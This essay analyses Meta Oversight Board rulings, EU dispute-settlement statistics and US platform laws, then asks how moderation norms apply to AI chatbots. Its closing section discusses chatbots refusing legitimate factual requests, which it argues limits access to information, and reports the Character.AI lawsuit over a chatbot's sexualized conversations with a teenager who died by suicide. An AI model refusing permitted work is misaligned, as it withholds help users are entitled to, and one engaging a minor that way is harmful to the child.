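In July 2022, someone posted a cartoon in a Facebook group that supported freedom for Iran. It showed the beard of Ayatollah Khamenei, then Iran's Supreme Leader, as a fist gripping a chained woman in a hijab. The caption said "marg bar" the "anti-women Islamic government" and its "filthy leader Khamenei". Read literally, the caption calls for the death of a named head of state, and a moderator removed the post as a threat.

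The user received a strike and couldn't post anything for seven days or in groups for 30. Meta's software closed the user's appeal without anyone reading it. After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the post under its newsworthiness allowance but maintained that it broke the rules. The Board disagreed, ruling in *Iran protest slogan* (2023) that the post had never broken the rule on threats.

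Meta fared poorly on the legality step because its public rules did not disclose the instructions that the moderator had correctly followed. Meta's moderators treated "I am going to kill X" as a threat and generally allowed "death to X". However, confidential guidance required them to remove "death to X" when X was a "high-risk person", a category that included heads of state.

Meta easily met the legitimate aim requirement because the rule protects people's lives and security. The Board agreed that a head of state can be at high risk.

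The Board decided the case on whether removing the post was necessary. Language experts told the Board that Iranian protesters commonly use the slogan to criticize the regime, meaning "down with Khamenei". The user wasn't a public figure, and Meta itself had concluded that the risk of violence was low. Removing the post therefore did nothing to protect Khamenei. The penalties added to the harm because the user posted a few days before Iran's National Day of Hijab and Chastity, when critics often organize protests. By the time Meta restored the post, that day had passed and the account restrictions had expired.

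The Board still supported restricting some calls for a person's death. It said that "marg bar Salman Rushdie" would be far more dangerous, since the novelist lives under a fatwa and had recently survived an attempt on his life. It also said that Meta should swiftly remove English "death to" statements about politicians during events like the January 6 riot in Washington, because English speakers rarely use the phrase as political rhetoric.

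The Board's ruling loosened Meta's practice as of July 2022, but it largely restored what Meta had done a year earlier. Meta had temporarily allowed the slogan three times before: during protests over fuel prices in 2019, during an election in 2021, and during protests over water shortages in 2021. It became more cautious after public criticism for allowing "death to" statements in another crisis.

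Its measured effect was uneven. Posts with the slogan became more common on Instagram, but Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* reports that the Board found no statistically significant change in Facebook groups and pages, where the disputed cartoon had appeared.

### When milder words are more dangerous

On January 3, 2023, a Facebook user posted a video of a Brazilian general telling people to "hit the streets" and go to the National Congress and the Supreme Court. According to The Brazilian Report, the captions included a call to "besiege" Congress as "the last alternative" after the 2022 presidential election, and one image showed a fire in the square outside Congress. Five days later, rioters stormed those buildings. Meta had left the video up, and the Board reversed that decision in *Brazilian general's speech* (2023).

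Both posts attacked a government. Telling people to go to Congress is much milder than saying "death to Khamenei", but the difference that mattered was the chance that somebody would act on the words.

The Board followed the same reasoning in *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025). In the summer of 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls in the English town of Southport, and false rumors that he was a Muslim asylum seeker set off a week of riots. The Board reviewed three Facebook posts from that week:

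- a text that urged people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where "migrants" and "terrorists" lived;
- an apparently AI-generated image of a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing smaller Muslim men, with the time and place of a gathering in Newcastle and the caption "Here we go again";
- another apparently AI-generated image, of four Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a crying toddler past the Houses of Parliament.

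Meta's software had kept all three up, and no human looked at them until the Board selected the cases. Meta then removed the text but defended both images. It said the image of the giant man contained no threat or target, and that its policy protects political speech around protests. The Board replied that by then rioters had attacked a hotel housing asylum seekers and burned a library, so anyone could see what "again" meant. It unanimously ordered Meta to remove both images.

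The six Rabat factors show how far apart the Iranian and British cases were:

| Factor | Iranian slogan (leave up) | British riot posts (remove) |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A state that represses dissent | Riots aimed at Muslims and immigrants |
| Speaker | Not a public figure | Not influential, though one image carried a prominent account's logo |
| Intent | To criticize the government | To encourage violence |
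| Content and form | A cartoon and a familiar protest slogan | Text and images that people would read as encouragement to join the riots |
| Reach | No figure given | Two posts had more than 1,000 views and one had fewer |
| Likelihood of violence | Low | Significant |

Reach is the weakest part of the case for removal. The three posts had small audiences, and the Board relied on their potential to go viral during severe disorder. Almost any post has that potential, so the argument works only if a riot makes each post much more dangerous than usual. That seems plausible, but the Board didn't show that any of them had led anyone to join the riots.

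In the Brazilian and British cases, the Board also knew what had happened after the posts appeared, as respondents in the Kozyreva experiment did. A moderator looking at the Brazilian video on January 4, however, had to guess what would happen next.

### A word with several meanings

The Board's largest loosening of Meta's rules concerns the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr". Meta removed every post that used the word for someone on its list of dangerous people, even in a news report, and gave the author a severe strike. It acknowledged that this led it to remove a lot of harmless speech, because people also use the word for someone who dies in an accident or as a victim of violence. Meta had been reviewing the rule since 2020 without agreeing on a replacement, and in February 2023 it asked the Board for advice.

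Meta offered three options: keep the ban, allow the word only in contexts such as news reporting or condemnation, or allow it unless the post contained other praise or a sign of violence. In *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"*, the Board chose something close to the third and most permissive option, and it accepted fewer signs of violence than Meta had proposed. Under its version, a moderator asks:

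1. Does the post show a weapon, state an intention to carry or use one (or urge others to), or refer to an attack on Meta's list of violent events? Does it break another rule, for example by glorifying the person's violence?
2. If so, is it reporting on the person, discussing them neutrally or condemning them?

Meta should remove the post only if the answer to the first question is yes and the second is no. Meta would normally remove a post that calls a dead militant "shaheed" beside a photo of him with a rifle, but a newspaper could publish the same photo and word in a report on his funeral.

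The old ban failed the last step of the test. Preventing terrorism is a legitimate aim, but other rules already prohibited glorifying terrorists, supporting them or inciting violence. The Board therefore thought Meta could pursue the same aim while removing far less speech. The Board had nearly finished its advice when Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. It delayed publication to check whether the advice still held, and concluded that it did.

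CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, described the Board's opinion in its *Shaheed* document as loosening the rules on glorifying violence. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the opinion, though it has mixed views on whether the Board changes policy in the long run.

The Oversight Board measured a 19.5% rise in widely viewed posts with the word "shaheed" after Meta changed its rule, comparing March–August 2024 with October 2024–April 2025 using 31,498 posts. The rule wasn't the only difference between the two periods. For instance, Israel killed the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar in October 2024, and many people presumably called him a "shaheed" online. Meta would have removed some of those posts under the old ban, so the new rule probably still accounts for part of the rise.

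### Labels, fakes and emergencies

The requirement to use the least intrusive measure gives the Board a reason to prefer labels to removal. For example, Meta left up a video of Joe Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter, which someone had edited so that he seemed to touch her inappropriately. In February 2024 the Board upheld that decision, because Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos made with AI in which people appeared to say things they hadn't said. But the Board thought this rule made little sense, and it recommended labeling altered content instead of removing it, unless it broke another rule.

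Meta began adding "AI info" labels in May 2024, and that summer it stopped removing videos solely for breaking the old rule. The change allowed videos that Meta would previously have deleted, but mildly restricted those it would have left unlabeled. According to the Oversight Board, over 29 days that October users viewed more than 360 million labeled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked for more information on 6 million of the Facebook items (about 2%) and 13 million of the Instagram items (about 4%). Labels can inform people who don't click on them, so these figures don't show how well the labels work.

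A case about a video of a sexual assault in India led to a more clearly permissive change. The Board recommended that Meta allow certain footage of harassment behind a warning screen if the user shared it to raise awareness. In the three months from December 2024, Meta's platforms carried more than 15,000 such posts, some of which Meta would previously have taken down.

The Board considers a label insufficient when a fake is part of a fraud. In June 2025 it reversed Meta's decision to leave up a post promoting an online game with an AI-manipulated video in which the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to endorse the game. Meta already banned scams that impersonate celebrities, but its ordinary reviewers didn't have the authority to enforce the ban. The Board asked Meta to enforce it more strictly.

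In the British riot cases, the Board said that whether an image breaks the rules doesn't depend on whether a machine made it, although AI could make such images much more common. Its 2026 orders to remove the deepfake of a British politician and the AI-generated video that bullied a young woman fit this position, since Meta's rules on hate speech and bullying also apply to real footage.

Emergencies can justify removing falsehoods that would otherwise get a label. Meta had been removing about 80 false claims about COVID-19, and in 2022 it asked the Board whether to continue. In April 2023 the Board advised Meta to keep removing claims likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm for as long as the World Health Organization's global emergency lasted, but to start reassessing each claim. The WHO ended the emergency the following month, which removed the Board's main reason for taking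 the claims down worldwide, even though they were still false.

### After Meta loosened its rules

Before Meta relaxed its hateful conduct rules in January 2025, moderators were supposed to remove a post saying either that the members of a religion "are killers" or that they "kill". The new guidance prohibits only the first, because Meta treats the second as a statement about behavior. The Board pointed out that both can dehumanize a whole group and that users would find the distinction arbitrary.

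The 11 decisions of April 23, 2025 were the Board's first to address these changes. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily, with no public sign that it had studied their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess how the changes might harm immigrants, LGBTQIA+ people and users in poorer countries, and to report back every six months. It didn't ask Meta to restore the old rules. It also reminded Meta to look for posts it had wrongly removed as well as those it had wrongly left up.

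A request to examine the risks of looser rules would have made little sense in December 2024, when the stricter ones were still in force. In that respect, the Board's advice became more restrictive because Meta had loosened its rules. But the Board said the January changes hadn't affected the outcome of any of the 11 cases, so it would have ordered that day's removals under the old rules too.

The decisions also show how the Board judges speech when there is no ongoing unrest. A majority upheld Meta's decision to leave up two videos that misgendered identifiable transgender people, because the videos contributed to a public debate and were unlikely to incite violence. A majority also decided that two other posts should be removed. One was by a Polish political party and used a racist slur, and the other portrayed immigrants as gang rapists. The Board thought these posts added to the risk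 of violence and discrimination before an election in which migration was a major issue. It had required a closer link to harm in the Iranian case.

In two other cases, users had posted South Africa's apartheid-era flag. The Board found that the posts broke Meta's rule on hateful ideologies, but a majority kept them up because removal wasn't the least intrusive way to address the harm. In every case where the Board ordered a removal that day, it found that the post broke one of Meta's existing rules. So it used human rights standards to override a rule and protect speech, but not to remove a post that Meta's rules allowed. This asymmetry fits the charter and limits how restrictive the Board can be when it decides individual cases, but it doesn't limit the Board's recommendations.

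### Community Notes

Meta replaced fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, which lets users write short corrections and rate each other's. An algorithm publishes a note only if enough people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Meta hadn't consulted the Board about its January 2025 changes, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*, but later that year it asked the Board which countries to leave out when expanding the program.

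The Board's 2026 answer, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, advised Meta to keep the program out of countries in crisis or prolonged conflict. It also advised excluding, at least at first, repressive countries where contributors might face retaliation and countries where organized networks have a record of spreading disinformation. AI makes the disinformation problem worse by helping these networks run many accounts.

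One of the Board's worries is that the algorithm may account for only one division between people, such as left against right. X's version assumes this, and Meta gave the Board no reason to think that its own version would be different. In a country where most members of two rival parties belong to the same ethnic majority, supporters of both parties might approve a misleading note about a minority. The algorithm would count this as agreement between opponents and publish the note.

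This advice is hard to classify as permissive or restrictive. A note leaves the post up, so withholding the program means that users' posts carry fewer notes. But the Board was partly concerned that notes would appear too slowly and too rarely to deal with harmful misinformation, which suggests that it wanted something stronger. It didn't say what, and it neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion. Meta had asked only about the choice of countries and had shared its performance data with the Board in confidence.

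### How far can the Board change Meta's rules?

Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law. It must respond to the Board's recommendations within 60 days but doesn't have to adopt them. The Board's most far-reaching change to Meta's rules, on the word "shaheed," came from one of these nonbinding recommendations.

By its own count, the Board had made 317 recommendations by August 2025, of which 74% were implemented, in progress or work that Meta said it already did. The detailed figures are less flattering:

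| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta implemented it | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta partly implemented it | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it implemented it or already did it, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying feasibility | 46 |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 |

(These rows add up to 315, not 317, and the first four make up 77% of them, not 74%. The Board doesn't explain either difference.)

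Published evidence shows full implementation of only 60 recommendations, or 19%. Including partial implementation raises the share to 34%. Some of the work in progress will surely lead to changes, and not everything Meta does is public. Still, the 74% figure is mostly made up of recommendations that Meta has promised to implement, started, partly implemented or says it was already following.

Critics can remain dissatisfied even after full implementation. SMEX, a digital rights organization based in Lebanon, called Meta's response to the "shaheed" opinion vague and complained that Meta still refused to publish its list of dangerous people and organizations.

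### Court, tribunal or fig leaf?

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thinks people have become too impressed by the Board. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024), she grants that it has become meaningfully independent of Meta, made the company more open and won reforms that campaigners had sought for years. But she argues that it has failed at its main task, explaining how principles designed to restrain governments should apply to a private company that moderates billions of posts. In her view, the Board cites human rights law without revealing the understanding of free speech behind its decisions.

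The British riot ruling offers some support for this. The Board found that users couldn't tell from Meta's public rules that threats against places were forbidden, a failure of legality much like the one in the Iranian case. It ordered the removals anyway, which is defensible because the posts also broke rules against threatening or demonizing people. But the Board didn't explain how much an unclear rule should count against a removal, so it is hard to predict how it will rule when the legality and necessity steps lead to different results.

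Douek also complains that the Board measures its impact by whether Meta adopts its advice rather than by whether users are better off, and that it avoids definitive answers in the most controversial cases. The Board has partly answered the first complaint since she wrote. Its figures on "shaheed" and on warning screens are counts of posts that people can see, although they don't show whether those people are better off. The second complaint still applies. In the Community Notes opinion, the Board raised serious doubts about whether the program could deal with harmful misinformation but took no position on whether Meta should expand it.

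Helfer and Land (2023), in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, argue that much of the skepticism about the Board comes from comparing it with a national court, which belongs to an established legal system that can enforce its judgments. They think the Board is more like an international human rights tribunal, which also depends on the consent of the parties it judges, faces far more complaints than it can hear and has little power to compel anyone.

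On this view, the Board's narrow powers are partly a strength. Meta can tolerate losing a case about one post, and over time the Board can use such cases to demand information, recommend wider reforms and build precedent. For example, in the Iranian case, a dispute over one cartoon, the Board sent Meta 29 written questions. Meta fully answered 26, and its answers revealed the secret guidance on high-risk people. The Board then sought new rules on threats, appeals and newsworthiness.

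Helfer and Land concede that Meta might resist if the Board pushes too far, or might cite the Board to fend off stricter regulation. They also acknowledge that governments and companies could misuse the Board's interpretations to weaken human rights standards elsewhere. The Board can't review how Meta ranks posts, handles political advertising or complies with local law, and it probably couldn't survive long without Meta's money.

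Douek judges the Board by a different standard than Helfer and Land do, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Helfer and Land ask whether the Board can gradually push Meta toward better practice, and the changes on "shaheed" and the Iranian slogan suggest that it sometimes can. Douek wants the Board to give reasons clear enough for people to work out the next hard case themselves. The Board has come fairly close to this on threats, where its rulings consistently depend on whether somebody is likely to act on the words. It has been less clear about speech that might increase hostility more slowly, as the split over the Polish and German posts shows.

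## Do other public bodies push platforms toward leaving speech up?

The Oversight Board reviews one company's decisions under a charter that leans toward speech. The European Union has created a separate system of dispute bodies, which mainly check whether platforms followed their own rules. In the largest set of figures from these bodies, the rulings seem to favor speech or removal depending on which ones we count. American lawmakers have passed some laws that push platforms to leave speech up and others that push them to remove it.

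### Who can complain in Europe?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, lets users take a dispute with a platform to a certified outside body. They can complain if the platform restricted their post or account, or if it left up a post they had reported. Users pay little or nothing, and platforms cover the costs. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine such bodies in eight EU countries. Each decides which languages and kinds of harm it will handle.

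Under Article 21 of the Act, platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith, but the rulings aren't binding, so a user who wants an enforceable order still has to go to court. The Oversight Board has more power over individual posts because Meta has promised to carry out the Board's decisions.

Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Meta's platforms, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, publishes the most useful figures for this question because it reports separately on content that platforms removed and content they left up. It isn't entirely independent of the Oversight Board, whose trust paid to set it up. Its staff decide whether a platform followed its own policies, which they interpret with reference to human rights. A ruling against a platform therefore usually means that the platform misapplied a rule, and the rule itself stays the same.

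The Centre occasionally goes further. A French user complained about a Facebook post claiming that people who don't identify as strictly male or female should consult a psychiatrist. Meta had reviewed the post and found no violation, but the Centre recommended removing it, based on the stated rationale for Meta's hateful conduct policy and the company's general principles. By contrast, when the Oversight Board ordered removals in April 2025, it found that each post had broken an existing rule.

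### The first report: mostly restorations

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* covers 1,565 decisions, 77% of them against the platform. In three quarters of those, the Centre recommended restoring a post or an account. That looks like strong evidence that outside review protects speech.

However, about two thirds of the rulings against platforms were default decisions. When the Centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre can rule for the user without having seen it. Such a ruling shows that the platform didn't cooperate, but not whether the post deserved to stay up.

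Most of the apparent preference for speech disappears if we leave out the defaults. On the most natural reading of the report's chart, the Centre reversed 54% of the 486 takedowns it examined and 46% of the 206 leave-ups. That gap could easily be chance. Most of the reversals restored content because most of the decided cases came from people who wanted content restored.

### The second report: mostly removals

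Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* overlaps with the first report by five months but covers far more decisions, over 10,200. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. This time it reversed decisions to leave content up more often (63%) than decisions to take it down (52%).

| What the platform did | Default rulings for the user | Cases the Centre reviewed | Reversed after review |
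|---|---|---|---|
| Took a post down | about 1,200 | 591 | 306 (52%) |
| Left a post up | about 1,100 | 2,160 | 1,350 (63%) |
| Suspended an account | about 5,000 | 132 | 45 (34%) |

(The default figures are approximate because the Centre gives rounded totals, and the last one includes a few disputes about pages and groups.)

Including the default rulings reverses the overall direction. In about 73% of all rulings against a platform, the Centre told the platform to restore something. In about 79% of the rulings in which the Centre saw the content, it told the platform to remove something. Both figures are accurate, but quoted alone they could give opposite impressions of what the Centre does.

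The two figures differ so much because platforms control the evidence in only some disputes. After a platform deletes a post, the Centre usually has to ask the platform for a copy. If the post is still online, the Centre can view it through the user's link. It therefore reviewed about two thirds of the leave-ups it decided, a third of the takedowns and under 3% of the account suspensions.

Platforms give various reasons for not sending the Centre content. Some have said they can't find it. YouTube objected that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. At the time, the Centre had been able to decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes.

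The reviewed cases are better evidence of the Centre's own judgment, but they aren't a fair sample of its disputes. In the second period, 61% of eligible disputes came from people who wanted a post, page, group or account back, but more than three quarters of the reviewed cases about posts involved posts the platform had left up.

### Hate speech accounts for the gap

The higher reversal rate for decisions to leave content up comes from a single policy area. The table shows how many decisions the Centre reviewed and how many of those it reversed.

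| Policy area | Takedowns reversed | Leave-ups reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 (58%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |
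| Misinformation | 0 of 12 (0%) | 96 of 310 (31%) |

Hate speech makes up two thirds of the leave-ups. When hate speech is excluded, the Centre reversed about 48% of leave-ups and 52% of takedowns, a small difference in the opposite direction.

The Centre also looks lenient or strict depending on the topic. On restricted goods, a category that includes posts about prescription drugs, it thought platforms removed too much and never that they left too much up. On misinformation, it mostly sided with the platform, whether the platform had removed the post or left it up. This differs from the American surveys in which majorities wanted false posts removed, but those respondents could say what they would do themselves, while the Centre was applying the platforms' rules.

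These figures probably don't show that the Centre is especially strict about hate speech, because the people who bring hate speech cases are unusual. Three campaigning organizations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, account for more than 1,000 of the decisions to leave content up that the Centre reviewed, and it sided with them 68% of the time. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its cases, which were mostly about posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or platforms hadn't assessed. Another organization submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026. Many of the comments compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's rules forbid, and the Centre ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed.

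These organizations often look for clear violations, partly to document how platforms fail. Someone whose own photo was taken down may complain even if it obviously broke the rules. This is the selection effect again, but here the complainants choose the cases, whereas a committee does much of the choosing at the Oversight Board. Without complaints from the three organizations, the reversal rate for decisions to leave content up would have been about 58%.

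The two reports come close to a natural experiment, because the Centre kept the same basic standard while its complaints changed. Cases about posts that platforms had left up rose from about 30% of the reviewed cases about posts to 79%. The Centre reversed half of the hate speech decisions it reviewed in the first period and 69% in the second, counting both decisions to remove content and decisions to leave it up. Platforms may also have enforced their rules less carefully in the second period, and the Centre took on new platforms and policy areas, so we can't attribute the whole change to the complainants. Still, the Centre's rulings shifted from mostly restoring content to mostly removing it without a new mandate.

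The Centre also charges platforms a fee for each dispute it decides, which gives it some financial reason to attract complaints. This could make it too ready to rule against platforms, but such a bias would help people who want someone else's post removed as well as those who want their own restored.

### Do other dispute bodies show the same pattern?

User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, finds against platforms even more often. Eder and colleagues, two of whom work there, report that 84.4% of its concluded proceedings in 2025 went against the platform. Among cases in which it carried out a substantive legal review, 72.1% went against the platform, compared with 59% at Appeals Centre Europe.

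Missing evidence also inflates User Rights' 72.1% reversal rate. In disputes about restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to supply the material, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, almost always for the complainant. The article doesn't separate reversed takedowns from reversed leave-ups, so we can't tell from the overall rate whether User Rights favors speech. Hungary's dispute body most often recommended restoring content or accounts or lifting a restriction, but that could reflect who complained, since we don't have separate reversal rates.

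Platforms also respond to these rulings very differently. At User Rights, the final outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had followed its rulings on complaints from the three campaigning organizations. In the rest, platforms rejected the ruling or didn't reply. So although most of the Centre's reviewed rulings against platforms called for removal, platforms have probably taken down few posts as a result.

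The DSA may have affected more speech through the platforms' own appeals. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) cites European Commission figures that platforms reversed nearly 50 million of the 165 million decisions users challenged internally, or about 30%. Users challenged removals, suspensions, reduced visibility and other measures, so many of the reversals presumably lifted restrictions on speech. But the law also pushes platforms to deal with illegal content, so this figure alone can't show whether the DSA leaves more speech up overall.

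### A law that requires removal

Legislatures have a much stronger claim to be public than any of these bodies, since voters choose their members. They can also make binding rules without waiting for an appeal.

The US Take It Down Act, which Donald Trump signed in May 2025, deals with sexual images that people publish without the consent of the person shown. It covers real images and realistic fakes, including those made with AI. Publishing such an image can be a crime. A platform that receives a valid request from the victim must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about. Congress gave platforms a year to set up a process for these requests, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't comply.

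Congress passed the law in response to a specific group, the victims of this abuse and their families, including teenage girls whose classmates had used AI to make fake nudes of them. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, and the House by 409 votes to 2. Few members wanted to defend these posts, and the harm to an identifiable person was easy to see.

For large platforms, the law changed enforcement more than the written rules. Meta, for instance, already banned intimate images shared without consent. Victims who once had to hope a moderator would act can now rely on a legal deadline.

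The Act could nevertheless lead platforms to remove some speech that nobody meant to ban. It protects platforms from liability when they remove an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and it doesn't require them to offer the person who posted it an appeal. A platform that receives a doubtful request therefore risks a penalty if it leaves the image up, but risks very little if it takes the image down. EFF and other digital rights groups warned that people would use false requests to get lawful material removed. By contrast, the DSA's dispute system accepts complaints both from people who want a post removed and from people who want it restored, so the dispute body has a chance to correct mistakes in either direction.

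### A law that limits removal

A Texas law passed in 2021, House Bill 20, pushes platforms toward leaving speech up. It forbids social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users from blocking, removing, demonetizing or reducing the visibility of posts because of the viewpoint they express. The law has some exceptions, including one for unlawful speech, but it would make many ordinary moderation rules difficult to apply. For example, a platform that allowed posts affirming that the Holocaust happened might not be able to remove posts denying it, even though most respondents in the Kozyreva experiment wanted such posts removed.

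The constituency for the Texas law was conservatives who believed platforms were silencing them. NetChoice and CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's later statement that the record reflected that Texas officials passed the law because they thought feeds were skewed against conservative voices. NetChoice and CCIA, trade associations whose members include the big platforms, sued Texas soon after the law passed.

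A federal judge blocked most of the law in December 2021. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, let it take effect in May 2022, but the Supreme Court blocked it again less than three weeks later. The appeals court then ruled for Texas in September 2022, holding that a platform isn't exercising free speech when it removes posts for their viewpoint.

In July 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. It held that the First Amendment protects platforms when they choose and arrange posts for their main feeds, and that Texas can't override those choices to get a different balance of opinion. But it didn't strike down the whole law, because the lower courts hadn't examined how it would apply to other services and functions. NetChoice reports that the ruling left the injunction in place.

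The case went back to the trial court, where the two sides were disputing in August 2025 which services and activities the law covers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton* listed the case as ongoing that November. A similar Florida law also remained blocked in June 2026, when a judge set a trial for September 8, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge orders fight over Fla. social media law to go to trial*.

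The Texas law pushes platforms to leave speech up, but Texas and the platforms dispute whether it protects free speech. Texas wanted to protect users from private companies, and the platforms wanted to be protected from the state government.

### The same legislature in both directions

Texas lawmakers have not consistently wanted platforms to leave more speech up. In 2023 they passed House Bill 18, which requires platforms to filter what minors see, including material that promotes or glorifies suicide, eating disorders, substance abuse or bullying. The law was meant to help children and their parents.

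In July 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel voted two to one to block the filtering requirement because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post (CNA, *US appeals court blocks part of Texas children's online safety law*). That decision may not last, because the full court has agreed to rehear the case (Law360, *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*).

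So one legislature told platforms to remove less content when conservatives complained of bias, and to filter more when parents worried about self-harm. It was a public body controlled by the same party both times.

Lawmakers responded to whichever group had persuaded them that it was being harmed. Victims of fake nudes wanted posts taken down, and conservatives who had lost accounts wanted posts left up. This is a more useful explanation of why a law restricts or protects speech than the legislature's mandate, because lawmakers write their own mandates. A law about intimate images restricts speech because Congress chose to legislate about intimate images, so pointing to the mandate would be almost circular.

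Appeals Centre Europe can't choose its mandate as freely, and the mix of complaints it receives seems to matter more. The Oversight Board's charter favors speech, and its committee can look for cases of either kind. The direction in which all three bodies push platforms follows their mandates and who complains to them more closely than how public they are.

That conclusion would be firmer if elected lawmakers, a panel of experts and a dispute body had all judged the same random sample of posts that platforms had removed or left up, following the same instructions. Any difference between their decisions could then reflect the kind of body each one is. The existing figures come from bodies that differ in their rules, powers and complainants all at once, so the figures could hide a modest effect of a body being public.

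## Which features of content moderation carry over to AI systems?

When Meta removes a rude poem about a president, the author loses something he wrote and had already shown to the public, whereas a chatbot that refuses to write the same poem takes only a few seconds of the user's time. A reviewer who would restore the poem on Facebook might therefore accept the chatbot's refusal, but there are also reasons to object more strongly to the refusal than to the removal.

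### Whose expression does a refusal limit?

Removing a post limits its author's expression. When an AI system refuses a request, users still have their idea and can write the text themselves, so their loss seems smaller, which favors stricter rules for AI. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses an argument by Fisher that would further weaken users' claim to protection. Fisher argues that even when users steer the system with prompts, the model makes many of the detailed choices about the text, so the result is not the users' own speech and does not deserve the same protection.

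But people also use chatbots to learn things, and someone who doesn't know which drugs are dangerous with alcohol can't write the answer themselves. Article 19, the treaty provision that the Oversight Board relies on, covers the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to express opinions. A refused user can often try another chatbot, but Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt argue that this helps less than it seems to. They accept that AI companies may adopt restrictive policies, but they worry that most people will end up using one of a few popular chatbots, so those policies will have a large effect on access to information.

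Fisher's argument works better for the poem than for the question about drugs. A reviewer could accept it and still want chatbots to answer more factual questions.

### Do people tolerate less from a machine?

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, surveyed people in 33 countries in October 2024 about controversial speech and generative AI. Fewer than half of respondents in each country supported AI generating content that might, for instance, offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. No more than 38% in any country approved of AI deepfakes of politicians. Jacob Mchangama, the think tank's director, reports both results in *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an article for FIRE, an American free speech group.

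People seem to be stricter about AI content even when the message is the same. In Latham's news report on the survey, Mchangama says, without giving percentages, that a majority of Americans would allow people to insult the flag but far fewer would allow AI-generated content that does so. Reason's *Survey*, an article on the American results, reports that 80% of Trump supporters and 74% of Harris supporters would tolerate offensive statements about religion. Fewer than half of Americans supported AI content of that kind, so the gap is probably more than 20 points. This comparison is rough because the 80% and 74% figures leave out people who supported neither candidate.

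The think tank asked about AI in separate questions instead of randomly changing the source of the same message. Someone can defend a citizen's right to insult the flag without wanting a company to sell a product that does it for him. Some of the gap may also come from a general dislike of AI writing. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people couldn't tell which texts a human had written, but they preferred texts labeled "Human Generated", even when the label was wrong. The experiment didn't measure which texts people would allow.

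Respondents in the 33 countries also wanted more control over AI than over social media, where larger shares favored no regulation or leaving it to the companies. For AI, regulation by both governments and companies was the most popular choice everywhere except Taiwan. Views on AI regulation don't simply reflect general attitudes to free speech. Pakistan had some of the lowest overall support for free speech, but NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds* lists it among the countries most permissive toward AI-generated speech.

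So a body that followed surveys like this one would probably make AI rules stricter about offensive content. But the fieldwork is two years old, and people who have since come to rely on chatbots may now be less willing to accept refusals.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of intimate, sexualized conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the developer, Character Technologies, and Google. The developer argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote, and that the precedents protecting books, films and video games from such lawsuits should protect chatbots too.

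On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. Dobson Santiago points out in *The Listener's First Amendment* that the company could now defend its users' right to receive speech, even though the court had not yet accepted that the output was speech.

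The title of the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), overstates the ruling. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* more accurately calls the ruling a "punt".

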